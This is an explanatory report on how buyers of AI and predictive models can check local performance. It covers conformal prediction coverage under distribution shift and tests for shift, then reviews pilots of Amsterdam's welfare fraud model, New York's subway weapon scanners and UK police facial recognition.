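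The city can't get that assurance from 19 complaints. Even if it uses the largest score as its cut-off, it can be 95% confident only that coverage is at least 85%. It would need 29 complaints to be equally confident of at least 90% coverage. The calculation is the same as for a test without errors (0.9^29 is just under 5%).

The higher cut-off also makes the sets less useful. The largest of the 19 scores is 0.94, and with that as the cut-off, the set would include every department with a probability of at least 6%. The complaint about the fallen tree would then get three departments instead of two.

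A buyer that has already used the standard rule can calculate a lower bound on its true coverage. For the 18th of 19 scores, the spreadsheet formula `=BETA.INV(0.05,18,2)` gives 77%, so the city can be 95% confident that its true coverage is at least that high.

### Large sets or lost coverage

When a model fails locally, setting the cut-off on the buyer's own cases keeps coverage near the target but makes the prediction sets larger. If the buyer keeps the seller's cut-off, the sets may stay small while coverage falls.

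Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, measured both effects on one model that sorted small photographs into ten categories. They changed the photographs' appearance and added increasing amounts of noise. The target coverage was 80%.

| Distortion | Coverage, original cut-off | Answers per set, original cut-off | Coverage, new cut-off | Answers per set, new cut-off |
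|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 76% | 0.91 | 80% | 1.02 |
| Moderate | 52% | 0.86 | 80% | 2.34 |
| Strong | 30% | 0.83 | 80% | 5.06 |

When the cut-off is calculated from the distorted photographs, the sets contain an average of five of the ten possible answers, which clearly shows that the model can no longer tell the categories apart. With the original cut-off, the average set size hardly changes, so a buyer without labelled cases would see little sign of trouble. These averages are below one because some sets are empty.

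The researchers also tried to recalibrate without labels. Treating the model's own answers as correct gave 29% coverage under strong distortion, because most of those answers were wrong. A more cautious version, which replaced uncertain answers with random ones, reached 78%, but only 53% on strongly distorted handwritten digits, so it can't replace local labels.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on images from three clinics. Its coverage also fell below the target on images from two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. The researchers suggest reweighting the calibration cases to match the local share of positives if a buyer knows only that this share differs from the seller's.

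*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) evaluated five models trained to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On held-out patients from the same hospital, all five had a perfect AUROC, and four met the 90% coverage target. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, using the calibration from the Indian hospital, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%.

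One of the models gave a single, confident-looking answer for every Boston patient, and 23.7% of those answers were correct. Exactly 23.7% of the patients had the disease, so the model had probably labeled everyone ill. If so, a buyer could have caught the failure by counting the patients it flagged. Another model returned an empty set for more than half of the patients, which a buyer could also have seen without knowing any outcomes.

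This test was deliberately harsh, and few purchases would go so badly. The Boston records lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. The disease was also much less common in Boston, and the models ranked patients there little better than chance. The study shows how far coverage can fall, but a buyer can't use it to predict how far coverage would fall in an ordinary purchase.

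Good coverage doesn't mean that a model is useful, either. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity in the blood of 936 patients from four studies. They calibrated on three studies at a time and tested on the fourth. Against a target of 90%, a model that used 7,660 separate genes covered 56% of outcomes on average, while one that used 50 summary scores covered 91%.

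Yet both models ranked patients about equally badly, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56. The second model kept its coverage but would hardly help a doctor decide which patients need more care. When the researchers calibrated on patients from the test study, coverage was close to 90% for both models, which suggests that differences between the studies caused the loss of coverage.

A buyer can check the seller's cut-off with a few dozen labelled cases. If coverage is 90%, about three of 30 prediction sets should miss the correct answer, and the chance of seven or more misses is only 2.6%. That chance rises to 99% if coverage has fallen to 56%, as in the sepsis study, but only to 39% if it has fallen to 80%. An exact binomial interval gives the range of coverage consistent with the buyer's result.

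### Yes-or-no products

Many purchased models answer a yes-or-no question, so the prediction set can only be yes, no, both or neither. Mehrtens and colleagues show that coverage is then a poor measure of how useful a model is. A product can reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single answer in 80% of cases, both answers in 10% and a wrong answer in 10%. Another can reach 90% by giving both answers in 90% of cases and a wrong answer in the rest. The first product might save staff a lot of work, but the second is useless.

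A buyer should therefore count how many cases get a single answer, which needs no labels once the cut-off is set. The guarantee applies to all sets together, so if 90% of them contain the correct answer, the single answers could be right more or less often than that. Mehrtens and colleagues object to researchers who keep only the single answers and treat the coverage target as the accuracy of those answers. They recommend *selective classification*, in which the model answers only when its confidence is high enough to support a stated accuracy.

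The method is better suited to tasks with several possible answers. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied it to grading prostate cancer on a five-point scale, a task on which specialists often disagree. With an 80% target, 37% of cancers got a single, correct grade and 43% got several grades, including the correct one.

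The system also produced prediction sets for 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently. These sets typically contained two grades and included 83% of the specialists' individual votes. A pathologist could use such a set as a realistic indication of where colleagues would disagree.

### Positives that the guarantee leaves out

When positives are rare, a model can reach its coverage target while missing most of them, just as it can have high overall accuracy.

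*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious case of this in intensive care. One model predicted whether patients would die in hospital. Its prediction sets contained the correct outcome for 89.5% of all patients, almost exactly the target, but for only 16.1% of those who died.

When the researchers multiplied the model's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, coverage among patients who died rose to 59%. When they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6% and the AUROC didn't change, so a buyer who saw only those two figures couldn't have told the three versions of the model apart.

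The usual remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group that matters, which researchers call *Mondrian* calibration. If the wholesaler wants 90% coverage among overcharges, it uses the 37th smallest score from its 40 overcharged invoices as the cut-off. There is then about a 3% chance that true coverage among overcharges is below 80%.

However, separate cut-offs can make more of the answers uninformative. When You and colleagues set separate cut-offs by outcome and by level of predicted risk, coverage among patients who died rose to 90.8%, but 64% of all patients then got both answers, "survives" and "dies". The model could not distinguish the two outcomes well enough to give these patients a single answer at that coverage, which was not apparent from the earlier output because fewer patients got both answers.

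Coverage can fall short for some groups of patients in the same way. In a test on seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues met their overall coverage target, but only ordinary moles were covered above that rate. The other six conditions fell short, including melanoma, the dangerous one. Setting a separate cut-off for each condition would require calibration cases for each, which are hard to collect for rare diseases.

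### How pooled results hide failing hospitals

Hospitals don't take the same measurements for every patient, and a model may be less reliable when one is missing. You et al. (September 2026) tried to correct for this. They chose a measurement that some hospitals recorded much more often than others, such as urine output, and set separate cut-offs for patients who had that measurement and those who didn't. They tested this with three kinds of model, on 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals and on six care units within another hospital.

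The researchers measured how far coverage was from 90% in the worse of the two patient groups. With all test patients pooled, the separate cut-offs reduced that gap in all six combinations of data and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. The results were different when they examined the 76 test hospitals one by one.

| Model | Reduction in the gap, hospitals pooled | Reduction in the gap, hospital by hospital |
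|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Decision trees | 0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Neural network | 1.2 points | 0.04 points |

For the decision trees, the method made results slightly worse at the average hospital, although the decline is small enough to be chance. More importantly, an improvement in the pooled results may hardly benefit individual hospitals. The paper gives two main reasons for this.

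Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The paper constructs an example with two hospitals of equal size:

| | Coverage when the measurement is recorded | Coverage when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% | 100% |
| Hospital B | 100% | 80% |
| Both hospitals pooled | 90% | 90% |

The pooled figures are perfect, but each hospital has a group of patients with twice as many misses as promised. This can happen even with unlimited data and no change between calibration and use.

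Pooling also gives more influence to hospitals where more patients lack the measurement. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients. At the first, 900 patients lack the measurement and their coverage is 90%. At the second, 100 lack it and their coverage is 60%. The pooled coverage for patients without the measurement is (810 + 60) / 1,000, or 87%, which looks nearly acceptable. Weighting the two hospitals equally gives 75%. You et al. show that the difference is the covariance between how common the group is at each hospital and how large the error is there. This effect explained the reversal for the decision trees.

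A buyer should therefore ask the seller for the coverage at each test site and the number of cases used to calculate each figure. Small samples make comparisons unreliable. In simulations of the two-hospital example, a comparison of two calibration methods was wrong or tied 64% of the time with 25 test cases per hospital and group, and 2% of the time with 1,000.

### Ten biopsies from another laboratory

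Coverage fails when cases stop being exchangeable, so a failure can serve as an alarm. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a system for detecting cancer in prostate biopsy images. They built it from 7,788 biopsies taken in a Stockholm screening trial and set aside 837 of them for calibration.

On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system made 14 errors without conformal prediction. With conformal prediction and a 99.9% coverage target, it made one error and referred 22% of the biopsies to a pathologist. The single error is encouraging, but the calibration set was too small to guarantee 99.9% coverage for each diagnosis. The standard rule requires at least 999 calibration cases of each, and the researchers had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers.

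The researchers then tested whether the method would detect a difference in biopsies from other sources. In one test, they trained the system only on images from one brand of scanner and ran it on 449 slides that had been scanned by both that brand and another. The tissue was identical, so only the scanner could explain a change in the results. Two other collections, from Karolinska hospital in Stockholm and from Stavanger, Norway, differed in both laboratory and scanner. On the second brand's images and on both of these collections, the prediction sets missed the correct diagnosis more often than the guarantee allows. When the images of the 449 slides came from the same scanner as the training images, the test detected no difference.

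To detect the difference, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works like this:

1. Take the model's predictions for the calibration biopsies and for the new ones.
2. At every possible value, compare the share of calibration predictions below it with the share of new predictions below it.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time when both groups come from the same source.

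The researchers drew random samples of increasing size from the new biopsies to estimate how many the test needed. It needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, 10 for the Karolinska collection and 12 for the Stavanger collection.

Those numbers are low because the differences were large. With 10 or 12 biopsies, the largest gap has to be roughly 40 percentage points before the test detects it. With 49, it has to be about 20 points, and with 100, about 14. The test would usually miss a change that shifts a tenth of the predictions at any of these sample sizes, although such a change could matter a great deal to patients.

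The paper's main text also doesn't report how often samples of these sizes detected the difference. Researchers often aim for 80%, which would mean missing the difference in one sample out of five. This study's researchers already had hundreds of biopsies from each source when they calculated the sample sizes, so a buyer facing an unknown change can't tell in advance whether 10 will be enough.

A buyer's test biopsies may also not be independent. The training biopsies came from 1,192 men, an average of between six and seven each, so a buyer's first 10 biopsies might come from two patients. An alarm could then be caused by two unusual men rather than by differences between laboratories.

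Even with such a small sample, an alarm gives the buyer good reason to stop and ask the seller about scanners and tissue preparation, provided the cases are independent and the buyer tested only once. If there is no alarm after 10 or even 49 cases, that is weak evidence that the model will work locally.

The alarm doesn't identify the cause either. Local pathologists made the diagnoses in Stavanger, while a single Stockholm specialist graded most of the other collections, so some of the difference there may have come from the pathologists. The test can compare predictions without diagnoses, but the researchers needed a diagnosis for every biopsy to establish that the prediction sets left out the correct one more often than guaranteed.

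Buyers can also use large prediction sets to spot individual cases where the model may fail, without collecting any sample. Olsson and colleagues ran the system on 179 biopsies of rare tissue types that were scarce or absent in its training data. The system made 44 errors without conformal prediction. Adding it cut the errors to three, but the system then referred 80% of the biopsies to a pathologist.

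This protection depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) examined a related method, which limits the expected share of missed positives, on three collections of retinal photographs from different cameras and populations. That method also assumes exchangeability, which failed when the method was moved from one collection to another.

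### Tests that run continuously

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a fixed sample size, so it isn't suited to repeated checks. Olsson and colleagues suggest that more refined tests might do better, and cite a 2012 test by Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues that checks exchangeability as cases arrive. Such tests use the same kind of imaginary bet as the running test of a seller's error rate, but here the buyer bets against exchangeability.

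Suppose the seller supplies the scores of its 200 calibration cases.

1. The buyer puts the 200 scores in a list and starts with a stake of 1.
2. When a new case arrives, the buyer adds its score to the list and notes where it ranks. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely.
3. If the score is in the highest fifth, meaning that the model fits the case badly, the buyer multiplies the stake by 2.5. Otherwise it multiplies the stake by 0.625.
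4. If the stake ever reaches 20, the buyer concludes that the cases are not exchangeable.

The bet is fair because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the chance of a false alarm is again at most 5%.

If half of the local cases fall in the highest fifth, the stake reaches 20 after about 15 cases on average. Four cases from that fifth in a row at the start would be enough, since 2.5^4 is about 39. But if only 30% fall there, the stake usually shrinks, and the buyer will probably miss the change with this bet. More advanced versions choose each bet based on the ranks so far, so they can detect changes that the buyer didn't foresee.

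The seller's scores have to come first in the list. If the list starts with the buyer's own cases, the test can detect a later change at the buyer's site but not a difference from the seller's sites. New cases gradually change the list, so after hundreds of shifted cases, high scores start to look normal. The buyer should act on the first alarm even if the stake later falls.

As with other tests for shift, some alarms will be harmless. For example, the wholesaler's invoices may arrive in batches from one supplier, which breaks exchangeability without making the model less accurate. The buyer should therefore check some labelled cases before rejecting the model.

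The choice of score determines what the test can detect. Scoring the correct answer requires labels, so the buyer can run the test only as outcomes arrive. The buyer can instead use 1 minus the model's highest probability, which needs no labels. This score detects changes in the model's confidence, but it would give the same result for the two towns with identical building records.

### Access and skill

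All of these methods need the model's probability for each possible answer, or at least one score that the buyer can sort.

| Use | What the buyer needs | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on local cases | A score for every possible answer, and preferably 100 to 200 recent labelled cases | A spreadsheet |
| Check the seller's cut-off | The cut-off or the finished sets, and at least 30 labelled cases | A spreadsheet |
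| Set cut-offs for separate groups | Enough labelled cases in every group | A spreadsheet for two or three groups, otherwise an analyst |
| Test one batch for a shift | The seller's calibration scores and a batch of local scores | An analyst, or someone who can use a statistics program |
| Test continuously | The seller's scores, and a stored score for every live case | An analyst to set it up, then anyone who can watch one number |

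The seller can send its calibration scores as a plain list of numbers, without any customer's data. Free software does most of the calculations, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues have published a program for their correction. The software can't check whether the calibration cases resemble future cases, so someone who knows the work has to judge that.

Collecting the labels is usually the largest job. AuntMinnie's *Locally derived calibration sets prove useful for predicting AI performance* describes a team that applied a conformal method to a tool for detecting brain bleeds, using 9,122 consecutive scans from six months. The labels came from the final reports of radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's output, so nobody had to read the scans again. A hospital with such reports can build a large calibration set with fairly little work, as long as it saves them before staff start using the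 model.

A buyer with only 30 labelled cases and a yes-or-no product is better off using them for an ordinary acceptance test. Counting errors measures the model's local performance directly, whereas a conformal cut-off set from 30 cases would leave real coverage uncertain. Local calibration becomes more useful once the model has passed the test and the buyer needs to decide which cases to send to a person.

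## What did public-sector pilots detect and miss?

Before deciding on permanent use, Amsterdam tested a welfare model on members of the public in 2023, and New York did the same with weapon scanners in 2024. Amsterdam found enough problems to stop using the model. New York learned how often its scanners raised false alarms, but not whether they could detect a gun.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's own staff built the city's model, Smart Check. The case is still useful to buyers because the model passed its early tests and then did badly on new applicants, even though the city could inspect and retrain it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

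When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer applications and be right more often about the ones it flagged. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged it if the score was above 0.56.

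Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on personal judgement.

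Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Applicants without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

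The city then reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. It gave cases worth investigating more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

During the pilot, from June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to score all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total. A flag could now lead to a real investigation.

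| Group wrongly flagged more often | Caseworkers | Original model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |

The model's bias had reversed and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

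Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the project, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in the autumn of 2024. That must be wrong, because Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check*, published in July 2024, already describes the council's decision.

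### What the earlier test could have predicted

The city could have predicted the extra investigations from the flag rate. It had almost a year of real applications and could have counted how many of them the reweighted model scored above 0.56.

Even the results on past investigations suggested that the model might flag too many people. Among people who did not warrant investigation, the original model flagged 26% of Dutch applicants and 44% of the others. These figures probably come from the past investigations, since they imply that about half of the people did warrant investigation. If only 7% of ordinary applicants did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag about 27% of Dutch applicants and 45% of the others. The true rates would probably be lower, because most ordinary applications are easier to clear than ones that have already made a caseworker suspicious.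 But a threshold chosen on such unusual data clearly needed checking. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias was harder to predict. The published accounts describe only one round of checks without consequences, and it came before the reweighting, so experts would not have reinvestigated applications that only the reweighted model flagged. A second round on later applications would have tested the correction more fairly, although it couldn't have revealed a change in who applied during the summer of 2023.

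Some of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more women than men. The 95% confidence interval would run from 7% fewer women to 62% more, so a gap of this size could be due to chance even with 1,600 applications. The actual counts may have been different. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed for most of the groups it examined, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

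The city could have found another problem before the pilot. The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The pilot's design prevented the city from comparing the model with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says this was because the model fully replaced the old screening. The Pulitzer Center, however, says a person reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, suggests how both accounts could be true. An enforcement employee checked each application the model flagged, and other staff could still refer ones it had passed. But a person who knows the model flagged an application isn't screening it independently.

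The city could have had caseworkers screen all 1,600 applications without seeing the scores. At their usual rate, they would have flagged about 110, enough for a rough comparison. Giving them a random tenth would have saved work but produced only about 11 flags.

Without that comparison, people still disagree about the result. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's less favourable account is better documented because it rests on counts that the city calculated at Lighthouse's request and that anyone can download, but the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

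Some objections didn't depend on the pilot. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, criticises the decision to stop because it returned the city to caseworkers whose screening was also biased.

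### New York's weapon scanners

In the summer of 2024, New York tried Evolv's weapons scanners at subway station entrances. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. They counted 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rider carrying a gun | 0 | Unknown |
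| Rider without a gun | 130, including 12 with knives | 2,619, minus any missed guns |

The trial measured the false-alarm rate fairly well, at 4.3% with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6% to 5.1%. The police wouldn't say whether the 12 knives were illegal weapons or ordinary tools that riders may carry, but counting them all as false alarms would raise the rate only to 4.7%.

That rate may not hold at other stations. In CBS News' *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say*, a reporter says an iPad set off the scanner both times she walked through it. A station used by office workers carrying tablets could have more false alarms than one near a beach. The police also didn't say how many riders refused a scan, how long each scan took or how many officers the scanners needed, so buyers can learn little from the results about what daily use would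 involve.

The trial provides almost no evidence about missed guns. The police didn't report searching riders who set off no alarm, so any guns those riders carried would have gone unrecorded. A scanner that reacted to tablets but never to guns could have produced the same results.

There may also have been no guns to find. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, 2,749 scans would include an average of 0.27 guns, with a 76% chance of none. At that rate, it would take about 590,000 scans to include 59 guns, and somebody would still have to search every rider to find any guns the scanner missed.

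Critics and defenders both drew conclusions the data can't support. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the trial "objectively a failure", partly because the scanners had found no guns. That would count against the scanners only if riders had carried guns past them. The society's complaint that police stopped 118 people without good reason has better support. Its lawyer thinks the knives were legal because police reported no arrests over them.

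The pilot could not show that the scanners deterred criminals, although City Hall said they had. The police pointed out that there had been no shootings at the 20 stations where scanners were used, but violent crime is so rare in the subway that a month without a shooting at those stations would be normal even without scanners. The police also averaged only about 92 scans a day in a system that millions of people use. To measure deterrence, the city would have needed similar stations without scanners and a much longer trial.

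The city did avoid the mistake of signing a contract before the trial. It got the scanners free for the trial, made no commitment to the seller, and planned to look at similar products from other companies.

### Planting cases with known answers

New York could have tested for missed guns by sending its own testers through the scanners. A planted test case is one whose correct answer is known because the tester created it. Such a test might work like this:

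1. Someone outside the scanning team chooses several guns, or disabled copies with the same metal parts, and several ways to carry them, such as under a coat or in a backpack beside a laptop.
2. Testers walk through at random times among ordinary riders. The officers operating the scanner don't know who the testers are.
3. A supervisor records each pass and steps in before anyone reacts dangerously. If that risk is too great, the team can run the test in a closed entrance instead, at some cost in realism.
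4. The team counts the misses. Fifty-nine detections without a miss would support a claim that the scanner misses fewer than 5% of such guns.

The passes need to vary, because fifty-nine trips with the same pistol in the same bag would mostly show how the scanner handles that pistol. At a demonstration, the scanner detected an armed police officer's weapon, but a single detection could happen with almost any miss rate.

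The city would have needed the real trial as well, because planted cases can't show how common guns are or how often ordinary riders set off alarms. If the planted test had shown that the scanner detects 90% of guns, and one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, then at the trial's false-alarm rate police would handle roughly 480 false alarms for every gun they found. The city could then have debated whether finding a gun was worth that many false alarms.

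A buyer can test for other rare events the same way. The wholesaler could add invoices with deliberate overcharges to a live run, and a hospital could add old scans with confirmed clots to the day's queue, provided staff remove them before anyone treats them as current. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or the test will make the model look better than it is.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

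*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that, in a recent trial, rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and comparing them with a list of people they wanted to find. They had one false match and made no arrests directly from the system. That is a very low rate of false matches, but, as in New York, the figures don't show whether the system missed people on the list or whether none of them walked past.

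The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has filled this gap for two other systems by planting people for the software to recognise. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the first test, which covered NEC software that police in London and South Wales were already using. The laboratory agreed its test plan with the police in April 2022, three months before collecting data.

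The laboratory recruited about 400 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, and photographed them. The recruits then each walked past police cameras about ten times, among the ordinary crowds, on four days in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode after each walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

The recruits weren't on the police's real watchlist, which avoided disrupting the operation. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it against its own list of about 178,000 police photographs. It added the recruits' photographs to the list to count how often the software recognised them. Any match made without those photographs on the list was a false alert. The laboratory also checked whether recruits already appeared among the police photographs, and removed four people's pictures.

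At NEC's default threshold, the software recognised the recruits on 89% of their walks. With a watchlist of 10,000, the laboratory estimated one false alert for every 6,000 people. At lower thresholds, Black recruits had significantly more false alerts than Asian or white recruits, so Mansfield recommended keeping the threshold at the default or higher.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of a rival product on the same videos. The table shows the test results at different thresholds. The last two columns are estimates for a watchlist of 18,000.

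| Threshold | Recruits recognised | False alerts in the test | People who caused them | False-alert rate, everyone | False-alert rate, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 370 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | None seen | None seen |

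Police guidance suggests a false-alert rate below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the software comfortably meets that limit overall but not for Black women, so the laboratory judged it unfair at that setting. A police force that looked only at the overall rate would have missed this disparity.

The laboratory judged the software fair at 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of fairness because only three people caused false alerts, far too few to compare groups. The estimate for Black women is only slightly better than the limit, and its standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be worse than the limit.

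Both products were tested on the same videos, so their results can be compared. Each recognised 89% of walks at the main threshold. The first had a false-alert rate of 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, and Corsight's had a rate of 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so on equal lists Corsight's software would have a little over half as many as the other product. That difference is based on only seven recruits with false alerts in one test and three in the other.

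Some test conditions may have made the results better than they would be in ordinary use. In the Corsight test, the recruits' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the videos, while a wanted person's photograph may be years old. Every test day was bright and sunny, and the laboratory told recruits not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. However, Mansfield notes that compressing the video may have made recognition harder. Neither test included the officers who decide whether to act on an alert.

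The share of walks that Corsight's software recognised also varied by day, from 84% to 93% across the five days, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. On Oxford Street, it was 84% on 7 July and 91% a week later. Different recruits came on different days, which explains some of the variation, but a police force elsewhere may not get 89% with its own cameras and crowds.

The mix of recruits also made one of the NEC results hard to interpret. The software recognised people under 20 less often than older people, but all the recruits under 18 came on the busiest day, when taller people often blocked the camera's view. The laboratory attributed the difference to both age and crowding but couldn't separate their effects. Spreading each age group across several days would have helped to separate them.

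The laboratory also tested the tool police use to search photographs in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, the tool's false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the AI Incident Database. For Black women, the rate was 9.9%. The tool used software from 2020 that its maker had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory tested the old version because police were using it.

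### What makes a pilot informative

The table compares the two pilots with the two tests of live facial recognition.

| | Smart Check | Subway scanners | NEC software | Corsight software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark set beforehand | Two criteria, without published limits | None reported | A rule for judging differences between groups | The same kind of rule, plus the 1 in 1,000 guideline |
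| Comparison group | Lost during the pilot | None | Earlier versions of the software | NEC software on the same videos |
| Known outcomes | Mainly for flagged applications | Only after an alarm | For every recruit's walk | For every recruit's walk |
| Tester | The city that built it | The police | An outside laboratory | An outside laboratory |
| Publication | Counts, code and versions of the model | Four sentences | Full report | Full report |

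A pass mark is useful only if the pilot is large enough to show whether the model meets it. Amsterdam wanted to know whether its model was free of bias and better than caseworkers. After the pilot, the project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but Groot Wassink stopped it because he couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. To measure the gap between men and women to within about 10%, the city would have needed roughly 700 wrongly flagged people in each group. The pilot couldn't have supplied that many, and subjecting them all to real investigations would have been wrong, so checks without consequences are a better way to collect this data.

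A pilot should compare the product with what the buyer would otherwise do. Neither facial recognition test compared the software with officers looking for wanted people themselves, so the tests can help a police force choose between products but not decide whether to use one. New York could have alternated days of scanner use with days of ordinary bag searches at the same stations, and compared the weapons found, the people stopped and the officers needed.

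Buyers can't always plant test cases. A court that buys a score for pretrial release, such as the Public Safety Assessment used in parts of the United States, can't invent defendants and see whether they return for trial. A local validation also has outcomes only for released defendants, since only they can miss a hearing, a problem known as selective labels. If judges saw the score, it may have influenced whom they released. The court can avoid that influence by calculating scores for a period before judges had them.

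An outside tester has less reason to hope for a good result. But the laboratory worked for police bodies, which chose the products and the questions, and its live tests didn't measure whether the technology leads to useful arrests. Amsterdam tested its own model and still reported poor results. Journalists also designed tests for the city to run on applicants' records that it couldn't legally share. This let outsiders check the city's results without seeing anyone's file.

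If pilot results aren't published, the next buyer may repeat a failed experiment. New York's mayor promised the subway results for months before the police released four sentences about them. Amsterdam was much more open, but the Algorithm Register still contains the city's claims from before the pilot, including that the model selects applications better than staff do. The entry lists the model as out of use but doesn't explain why, so another city that relied on it could conclude that the model had worked.

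Results can also arrive too late. Police could search the national database with facial recognition from 2014. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that government tests in 2022 found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. The National Physical Laboratory's findings came out in December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy head of Britain's data regulator said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the government and police.

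The government said it had already tested and bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. In November 2026, it announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

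## Who can do the testing when the buyer has no analyst?

A buyer without an analyst can get help from the seller, a larger institution, a shared testing service, an assurance lab, or software that runs the test on the buyer's own computers. Any of these can do most of the statistics. The buyer still has to find typical cases, judge the labels and decide how many mistakes it can accept.

### How many hospitals test their models

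The best figures come from a yearly survey of US hospitals, which 2,425 hospitals answered in 2023. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that about 65% of them used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 61% and 44% figures count only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models.

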